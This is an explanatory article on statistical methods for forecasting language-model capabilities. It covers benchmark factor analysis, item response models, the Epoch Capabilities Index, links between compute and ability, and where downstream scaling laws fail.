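Suppose a model's score on each of ten benchmarks is the sum of a part that depends on the model's scale and a part specific to the benchmark. If the models differ so much in scale that the first part has nine times the variance of the second, any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9, and the first principal component explains 91 per cent of the variance. Among models of similar scale, the scale part might have only a quarter of the variance of the specific part. The correlations between the same benchmarks would then fall to 0.2, and the first component would explain 28 per cent.

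There is a strong common ranking of this kind in data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI notes that correlations will be higher for benchmarks with results spanning many years, because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task.

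### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns tested whether the general factor is largely a proxy for model size, using the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 groups of questions in BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between the groups was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count could predict, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the common ranking but leaves a good deal unexplained.

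Part of what remains may still come from scale, because parameter count ignores the amount of training text. Some may come from differences in how efficiently model families use compute. The general factor may combine all these influences, which would make it closer to Llama-2-equivalent compute than to parameter count.

Kearns's own method, the structured capabilities model, has two equations:

ability = w log(parameters) + remainder

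transformed score = sum of (loading × ability) + error

Each ability has its own w, and each group of questions has its own loadings and error variance. The transformation adjusts the scores for guessing and straightens the S-curve. The model is close to the joint fit described earlier, but it has five abilities, uses parameter count instead of compute, and works with average scores. Latent factor models leave out the first equation, while observational scaling laws leave out the error in the second.

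### The fit and the factors

The table compares two versions of the factor model, both fitted to the transformed scores. CFI measures the improvement over a model in which all groups of questions are unrelated, so higher is better. Lower is better for RMSEA, which measures misfit, and for AIC.

| Version | CFI | RMSEA | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without model size | 0.984 | 0.062 | 222,038 |
| With model size | 0.978 | 0.068 | 218,743 |

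The version with size has a slightly worse CFI and RMSEA but a much better AIC, and Kearns concludes that it explains the data more simply. The better AIC is good evidence that size helps predict scores, as any scaling law would imply. It does not show that the general factor is only size, because the other version had no information about size.

The factor loadings do not settle the question either. In an ordinary linear factor model, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent, which Kearns takes as evidence that the dominant factor was illusory. But the version with transformed scores and no size information gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the dominant factor disappeared when Kearns transformed the scores, before adding size.

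The three factors also rise at different model sizes. The first to rise loads most strongly on simple tasks such as counting objects. The next is associated with logical deduction and sarcasm, and the last with keeping track of several changes in sequence. Kearns interprets the factors as distinct capabilities, but they may partly be groups of easy, medium and hard tasks, because small models score near chance on hard tasks, so their results there are mostly noise.

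### Predicting held-out tasks

In a second experiment, Kearns left out one group of questions at a time and estimated abilities from the other 18. A regression on these abilities, fitted to the bottom 80 per cent of the left-out scores, then predicted the top 20 per cent. Kearns compared this method with predictions from principal components, as in observational scaling laws, and from parameter count alone. The table gives the mean squared errors on the transformed scale, averaged over the 19 groups.

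| Method | Bottom 80% (used for fitting) | Top 20% (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Parameter count alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |

The structured model predicted better than principal components on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). One group, about the order of events in time, accounts for about 70 per cent of that difference. Without it, the average errors would be 0.89 and 0.99. These results weakly support the claim that allowing for measurement error makes abilities generalise better.

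Both methods used each test model's other scores, as in the tests by Ruan and colleagues. The parameter-count baseline didn't use those scores, and its error was about three times that of the structured model.

### Agents, vision and mathematics

Recent models give some evidence of a second dimension unrelated to overall capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on the benchmarks that contributed most to it.

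The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on visual tests and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI filled in many missing scores using similar cases, which makes a borderline component harder to trust.

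Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, separate abilities rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Both would produce similar benchmark data. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had focused on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

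The difference between the two worlds matters for extrapolation because, in a contingent world, an ability could stop rising with compute as soon as developers stopped working on it. The pattern may already be changing. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the gap in mathematics was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 than for earlier Claude models.

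### Adding people to the scale

A single ability scale is harder to defend when the test-takers include humans. Most people find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but score near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many language models do well on GPQA but struggle with ARC-AGI, and a single ability can't explain why people outscore these models on one test and score below them on the other.

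A four-ability extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, includes people for this reason. Its axes are abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores much better than a single-ability model did. But only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs found different axes until the researchers added assumptions about which people and models should be stronger. The axis for older tests is also hard to interpret, because nobody had run the tests that define it on recent models.

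### Two planning abilities?

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for separate abilities within one field, planning. It tested 11 models from three families on 1,040 problems of eight types. The models answered directly, with chain of thought, or with files for recording their search.

Their preferred item response model was noncompensatory and had two abilities. Operational reasoning, which includes working out what an action would change, improved with model size and chain of thought. Structural enumeration, which includes working out whether a goal can ever be reached, stayed flat. Accuracy on held-out answers was 86.1 per cent with both abilities and 84.7 per cent with one. Adding a third or fourth ability gave little further improvement.

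Huang and colleagues argue that strength in one planning ability cannot offset weakness in the other, because a compensatory model with two abilities hardly improved on a model with one. However, their compensatory model gave both abilities the same weight on every item, so its predictions depended on the abilities only through the sum θ₁ + θ₂, which is a single number for each AI model. They therefore compared two versions of the one-ability model.

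The support from BIC is also fragile. BIC penalises each parameter by ln(m), where m is the sample size. The published AIC and BIC values imply that Huang and colleagues set m to 9. If they had set it to 10 or more, BIC would have favoured one ability.

The better held-out predictions do not depend on BIC, but they may reflect low ceilings on some tasks instead of a second ability on which models differ. If all models have nearly the same structural enumeration ability, σ(θ₂ − z₂) is nearly constant for each item and acts as an upper limit on the chance of success, like the fourth parameter that Zhou and colleagues used. The consequence for forecasting is similar, because scores on those tasks would level off as operational reasoning improved.

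### Safety benchmarks

A single score works less well for safety than for capabilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* estimated a separate ability on each of eight benchmarks, then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance, two 69 per cent and three 77 per cent. The three factors were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context.

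Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. As a result, abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones. A plain average of the three cancels much of what they have in common. Rankings from 25 adaptively chosen questions correlated at 0.79 with the full ranking on this average. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the correlation to 0.96.

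The exact number of factors is less certain, since some criteria favoured three and others two. For a multidimensional item response model fitted directly to the answers, BIC was best with two abilities, while predictions for held-out models kept improving up to four, though only slightly after three. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* therefore treats only the finding of at least two factors as robust. A developer can deliberately make a model more or less willing to refuse, so training compute alone is unlikely to predict the model's score on the refusal factor.

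### The case for a single number

A single ability explains much of the variation in models' scores across many capability benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) concluded that the Open LLM Leaderboard appears to rank models on one characteristic.

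Abilities that sound different may be highly correlated across existing models. Paquin and Jain gave each model one ability for the science, technology and mathematics subjects in MMLU and another for the rest, and the two had a correlation of 0.965. Separating them improved the fit, but linking each one to compute separately would do little to improve a forecast of the total MMLU score as long as the two continue to rise together.

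Estimating more abilities also requires more data. The two-ability planning model had 2,178 parameters, twice as many as the one-ability version. The largest multidimensional safety model had up to about 25,000 parameters, estimated from only 134 language models. In a forecast, each extra ability adds a slope that must be estimated from the same few small models, and an imprecise slope can add more error than the extra ability removes.

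### A compute link for every ability that matters

These drawbacks are worth accepting when the target benchmark depends on an ability that responds differently to compute. Suppose an item requires two abilities, as in the noncompensatory model, with a difficulty of 1 on each. The first ability follows the link from the earlier example, θ₁ = log₁₀ C − 21, and the second stays at 1 for all models. The table compares the true chance of success with a single S-curve fitted to the three smallest models.

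| | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 6% | 13% | 25% | 37% | 44% |
| Single fitted curve | 6% | 13% | 25% | 44% | 64% |

The two rows agree to the nearest percentage point for the models used in the fit, but the forecast at 10²⁴ FLOP is 20 points too high. The true chance cannot exceed 50 per cent unless the second ability improves. A forecaster could discover this limit only from other items that measure the second ability more directly.

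Real factors differ in how they respond to scale. In the study by Ilić and Gignac, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with parameter count, compared with 0.11 for the reading and knowledge factor. The latter rose sharply up to 10 or 15 billion parameters, then fluctuated, and had essentially no relationship with size above 45 billion. A linear link between ability and compute, fitted to the smallest models, would not have predicted that the rise would stop.

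The share of variance a factor explains today is a poor guide to its future importance. If frontier models become more alike in general ability, smaller factors will account for more of the differences between them. Some factors may also be hard to detect in small models. For example, the factor that Kearns associated with keeping track of changes explained only 14 per cent of the shared variance and was present mostly in the largest models.

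## What can be forecast when compute and item-level answers are not published?

Developers of the strongest models usually publish average benchmark scores, but not the models' answers to individual items or their training compute. A forecaster can still fit an item response model to the averages by treating each benchmark as a single item. Linking ability to compute or release date is then a separate step.

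### One benchmark, one item

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(d(θ − z))

Here z is the difficulty of a whole benchmark and d is its discrimination. A benchmark whose tasks range from very easy to very hard has a low d.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They fitted a statistical model to the scores by least squares and fixed its scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The fit used neither compute nor release dates, so any trend in ability over time comes from the scores.

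In cross-validation, predicted scores were typically off by about 10 percentage points. A straight line clipped at 0 and 100 per cent did as well as the S-curve, so the data do not show which shape is right. The choice matters most for very hard benchmarks, where the S-curve gives a weak model a small chance of success and the clipped line gives it none until its ability passes a threshold.

### How overlapping models join benchmarks

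Two models can share a scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models connect them. The table gives a hypothetical example.

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | not tested | 73% |

Suppose both benchmarks have d = 1 and benchmark A has a difficulty of 0. The old model then has an ability of 0 and the middle model an ability of 2. Since the middle model scores 27 per cent on benchmark B, the difficulty of B must be 1 unit above that model's ability, at 3. The new model's ability is 1 unit above the difficulty of B, at 4.

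An error in one score carries through to the later estimates in the chain. Scores near the ceiling are less reliable for linking because a small difference in score there implies a large difference in ability. If the middle model had scored 90 per cent on benchmark A instead of 88, its estimated ability would be 0.2 higher, and so would benchmark B's difficulty and the new model's ability.

One connecting model is not enough when the discrimination of benchmark B is also unknown. The middle model's score of 27 per cent fits a difficulty of z = 3 with a discrimination of d = 1, but it also fits z = 2.5 with d = 2, which would make the new model's ability 3 instead of 4. A second connecting model with a different ability would determine both z and d. New benchmarks often lack such models, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, on which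 few models have done well.

### Adding compute afterwards

To link ability to compute, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in training compute but shared a training method. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. Their slopes give the change in ability per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 2.3 times the slope to ability.

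| Family | Slope β | Gain in ability from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.39 |

The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year. At the average slope, compute would have to grow about 26-fold each year to produce that gain on its own. Better training methods must therefore account for part of the improvement, unless frontier developers gain much more from additional compute than Meta did.

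That possibility is hard to rule out, because the link between compute and ability for closed models is estimated from open ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that direct estimation is difficult because compute figures are much scarcer for closed models and the developers of closed models focus less on small ones. Ruan and colleagues found a fourfold difference in slope between Llama 2 and OPT, so another developer's slope could be well outside the range in the table.

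Guessing a closed model's compute adds another error. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate it, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less. Assuming ten times too much compute would misplace a model by 0.39 units, or about eight months of progress at the frontier.

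### How fast do compute requirements fall?

Better methods raise the intercept α in the compute link, and the same slope, 0.168, determines how much compute they save. Ho and colleagues estimated that α rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, excluding those trained to imitate a larger model. A developer could therefore reach the same ability each year with about one-sixth of the compute needed the year before, since e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9.

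This estimate is very sensitive to the slope, as the results for the separate families show.

| Slope taken from | Slope β | Annual rise in α | Annual fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A lower slope raises the estimate in two ways. If compute contributes less, better methods must account for more of the observed progress, so the rise in α is larger. Each unit of that rise would also take more compute to match. Both effects are inside an exponential, so a modest difference in slope makes a large difference in the result. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to exclude it, so they give an overall range of 1 to 50.

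Other methods do not narrow the range much. Fitting one slope to all models with known compute gave a slope of 0.22 and a 2.7-fold annual fall in the compute needed to reach a given ability. This slope is probably too high, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and a single line attributes some of the gain from better methods to compute. Ho and colleagues also looked for later models that reached a given ability with less compute. The annual reduction ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, depending on the ability they chose.

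### Forecasting from the date alone

A forecast by date does not use the link between ability and compute. It assumes that whatever has driven progress, including growth in compute, will continue at the same pace. The 95 per cent interval for the frontier's growth was 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. The rate hardly depended on which benchmarks were in the data. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median rate was 0.54 units a year.

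Extending the line gave an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42 and the forecast to about 3.8. The choice of starting date therefore changed the forecast by more than a year's progress.

Ho and colleagues tested the approach by fitting a line to the frontier models available by September 2024. The line slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when every model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. This shows that extrapolating a smooth trend can miss a change in method. It does not show how large the error usually is, because Ho and colleagues chose this cutoff as the most pessimistic one.

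### From ability to task length

An ability of 4.4 has no obvious practical meaning, so Ho and colleagues converted it into a time horizon. This measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. They fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 per cent of the models with both measures, and checked it on the rest:

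time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69θ − 4.58)

On the held-out models, ability explained 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond explained 75 per cent, and the median for 18 single benchmarks was 62 per cent, which suggests that combining benchmarks improves the prediction.

The formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours. For October 2028, Ho and colleagues forecast 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours, since an ability of 4.5 corresponds to about 2,800 hours, which is 17 such weeks or about 70 working weeks of 40 hours.

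The exponential also magnifies small errors in ability. An extra 0.1 increases the time horizon by 45 per cent, so raising ability from 4.4 to 4.5 lengthens it from roughly 1,900 to 2,800 hours. Both figures are hundreds of times longer than the GPT-5 estimate, and no data support extending the straight line that far.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a continuously updated version of this method on a different scale, which Epoch AI fixes by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI also estimates it without assuming how ability relates to compute, date or developer.

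In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which estimates abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by drawing thousands of plausible sets of values. Epoch AI reports each model's average ability across these draws, with a 90 per cent interval. The fit assumes that scores follow a Beta distribution, as in Truong and colleagues' method. Each benchmark has its own noise level, so erratic benchmarks have less influence. A model needs at least four adjusted scores between 10 and 90 per cent.

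*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents better-justified uncertainty and direct comparison of models as the main benefits of the switch to a Bayesian model. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about 1 point on average. It gives a 72 per cent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 per cent probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

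Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set the record in that update at 174. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166.

These scores allow a rough check of the 2025 forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the index and 0.68 to 0.84 units apart on the older scale, depending on the version of Sonnet. Growth of 0.55 units a year therefore equals about 13 to 16 index points a year. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, that rate gives a score of 166 to 170 in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra is within this range, and Claude Fable 5.2 is at least 4 points above it.

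By the same conversion, ten times the compute adds roughly 10 points. How much this raises a score depends on the benchmark. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their discriminations are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. The table starts with a model whose ability is also 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 50% | 50% |
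| With ten times the compute (+10 points) | 69% | 89% |
| After a year at 14 points a year | 75% | 95% |

This forecast goes all the way from compute to score without item-level answers. It uses a slope from old open models and an approximate conversion between two scales. It also predicts a single benchmark, where the typical error was about 10 percentage points even for existing models with scores on other benchmarks.

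### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI found that the frontier has improved by 14 points a year, the rate in the table, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. Such an acceleration might be an early sign that AI systems are speeding up AI research, so Ho and colleagues built a detector for it. The detector fits a line with one bend to frontier models' abilities over time, chooses the date of the bend, and raises an alarm if the slope afterwards is at least twice the slope before.

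On simulated data with moderate noise, the detector flagged a doubling of the pace within two to three months. It also gave false alarms in an average of 38 per cent of simulations without any acceleration, with rates from 14 to 54 per cent depending on the noise and the period covered. If a real acceleration occurred in 10 of 100 periods and the detector caught all of them, it would also give about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

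On the real data, the slope rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95, which is just too small to trigger the alarm. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration of 90 per cent in the same month, and a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. April 2024 is several months before the first reasoning models, so either the acceleration began without them or the method cannot date a change in slope that precisely.

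Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a stricter test because trends are judged by their forecasts. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to data up to a given date, predicted the following six months, and repeated this as more data came in. It did this for the ECI, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML. For the mathematics index, it had results on individual questions, so it could fit an ordinary two-parameter item response model.

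On the first three measures, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data were not enough to determine the exact growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on these conditions. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. Forecasts that apply the index's overall growth to a benchmark like WeirdML, including the one in the table above, may therefore be too high.

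Separate evidence points to a later acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss. OpenAI published this loss for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. This measure does not depend on a choice of benchmarks, but it covers one company and one kind of text. On the ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 was above the trend for earlier reasoning models, a result that Bogaart and colleagues treat as a single data point.

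### Anthropic's own version

Anthropic uses an adapted version of the index to track the pace of its models' progress. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of online notes, traces this use to the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing risks from its models. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, says the data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

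Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the two sets are only weakly linked and scores from the two indexes are not directly comparable. The scores are still close for older models. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 143 and Anthropic gives it 142.5. For o3, the scores are 147 and 149. The weak link probably matters more for new Claude models, whose scores can depend heavily on benchmarks with no results from other companies' models.

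A developer can also score models before releasing them. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's index alongside its pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's proposal that laboratories pace their work by limits based partly on loss. The graphs included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 describes the November model as a marked improvement on Claude Fable 5.2.

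Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 compared with 149). Even an accurate forecast of loss would therefore have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

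### Points without a natural unit

The index's unit is a convention, like that of any ability scale, and the same gain in points can mean very different changes in performance on different benchmarks. Raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

A more serious difficulty is that claims about acceleration require equal steps along the scale to mean the same thing. Suppose the best models in three successive years have abilities of 1, 2 and 3. Replacing each ability with its exponential gives 2.7, 7.4 and 20, which keeps the models in the same order but turns steady progress into accelerating progress. The assumed S-curve makes the first set of numbers correct and the second wrong. A clipped line fits the scores equally well, so the spacing depends partly on that assumption. Epoch AI's tests are reassuring because three differently constructed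 measures accelerated at about the same time.

Ability estimates based on benchmark averages also depend on how researchers group questions into benchmarks. Suppose a model's coding score implies an ability of 1 and its mathematics score an ability of 0, and both benchmarks are equally informative. The combined estimate is about 0.5. If someone splits the coding benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, coding counts twice and the estimate rises to about 0.67, though the model's answers are the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend moving to item-level results. A Bayesian fit would have the same problem, and its interval would be too narrow because it would treat the two halves as independent evidence.

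Developers may also train for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the index may understate the gap between open and closed models. Ho and colleagues tested for such training by comparing estimated abilities on recent benchmarks that major developers had reported and on ones they had not. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress, but splitting the benchmarks at random often produced differences of similar size.

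### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

A single score also hides specialisation, such as the coding strength behind Epoch AI's second component. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On an index of software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. Both overall scores had risen by 2 or 3 points by late October, so an existing model's score can change by as much as the gap between rivals.

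Epoch AI has compared the index with performance on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the first round, in which six models made one attempt at each of 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. The models had about as much context as a new employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent.

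*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors in November. The two were roughly level at the top of the ECI, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on Epoch AI's tasks, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model scored higher on the index than the one tested in October but was no better at this work.

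A 17-point gap is not unusual for this method. If each score typically misses its prediction by 10 points, and the misses are independent, two models with identical ability will typically differ by about 14 points on any one benchmark. The index can track the average over many benchmarks well and still be too imprecise to predict which of two leading models will do better on a particular job.

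## When does training compute stop predicting ability?

The equation θ = α + β log C predicts ability (θ) from training compute (C) as long as everything else that affects ability stays fixed or changes in step with compute. It fails when scores on a task do not improve steadily with scale, or when developers raise ability in ways that barely change training compute.

### Tasks without a smooth trend

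Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed results on 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024 under the title *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. The earlier study had reported that scores follow a simple function of the loss:

score = a + b·eᵏᴸ

where L is the loss on held-out text, and a, b and k come from the fit. Lourie and colleagues found a close fit on only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, fluctuated widely, had no trend or jumped suddenly.

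An item response model can describe the sudden jumps in scores, which fit an S-curve better than a straight line, but it can't describe the tasks on which larger models did worse.

The 39 per cent figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. Lourie and colleagues describe the unreliability as a problem with current practice that better methods may overcome.

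### The choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison

Loss depends on the text researchers use to measure it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, which is more varied. When they measured loss on C4, the two groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models appeared better with one text and the C4 models with the other.

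Both comparisons used the same models and scores, and only the horizontal axis changed. RedPajama includes a lot of code, which C4's filters mostly removed. RedPajama models probably had a lower loss on code without being any better at HellaSwag, which made their scores look low for their loss.

Training compute does not depend on a held-out text, so this problem affects the link between compute and ability only when loss stands in for compute. Differences in test procedure affect the links from both compute and loss to ability. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with results from 200 checkpoints in the *DataDecide* suite on ten shared tasks. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean trend in *DataDecide*. The two projects had used different prompts and model architectures, and a different number of answer options for CommonsenseQA.

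BoolQ showed no trend in the *DataDecide* models and a clearer one in the older data, which covered a wider range of losses. A forecast can therefore fail because the small models are too similar, even if the task itself scales normally. It can also fail because the test is faulty. The software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their experiments had wrong answers in its copy of SocialIQA, so Lourie and colleagues excluded that test from their analysis.

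### Why do other studies report success?

Studies that predicted scores well mostly held more things constant. Bhagia and colleagues had an average error of about 4 points using one training recipe and measuring the loss on each task's own answers. Truong and colleagues found that ability was linear in log compute on ten benchmarks after they fixed the data mixture.

For training compute to predict ability, using the same pre-training data across models appears to matter most. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the pre-training data determined how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on other texts and on tasks. Model size, training settings, tokenizer and even large differences in architecture generally had little effect on this relationship.

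Averaging over tasks also makes predictions from compute more reliable, because irregularities on different tasks partly cancel out. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) summarises Owen's results as showing that compute predicted the combined score on a large set of tasks but not the scores on individual tasks. A forecast of general ability is therefore better supported than a forecast for one benchmark.

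The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Compute can predict performance well when the models share one data mixture and span a wide range of sizes, and the score is averaged over many items. Combining models from different developers breaks the condition of a shared data mixture, as Ruan and colleagues found when they gave each model family its own intercept and slope.

### Badly tuned small models

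A link between compute and ability fitted to small models also depends on how well researchers trained those models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws at 268 million. They varied how many combinations of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, no scaling law was visible, and with 16, the results were too noisy to estimate one. It took 64 combinations to get a clear but imprecise law, and 256 to get an accurate one.

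Small models need this effort because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. If researchers try the same small number of settings at every size, the small models will usually fall further short of their best possible performance than the large ones. The line fitted to the models' abilities is then too steep, so the forecast is too high.

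Thorough tuning is practical at this scale because a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single GPU. But Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, and they use small experiments mainly to learn which design works better as models grow.

### Forecasting agents from release dates

Developers rarely publish the training compute of frontier models, so Pimpale and colleagues tested whether release dates could replace it. They compared six methods on 38 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Two methods used an S-curve to predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. The other four used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability from compute or date, then an S-curve to predict the score from that measure. The measure was either the first principal component of benchmark scores or the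 Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

They divided the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next group's scores, then repeated this with more groups in the fit. Their compute figures covered only pre-training, with an adjustment for models trained on unusually large amounts of text for their size. The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points.

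| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date worked best when combined with an ability measure, probably because it reflects better training methods as well as growing compute. This advantage applies only to frontier models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for all models, the typical error was 10.2 points using compute and 14.6 using release date, because developers release small models at the same time as large ones.

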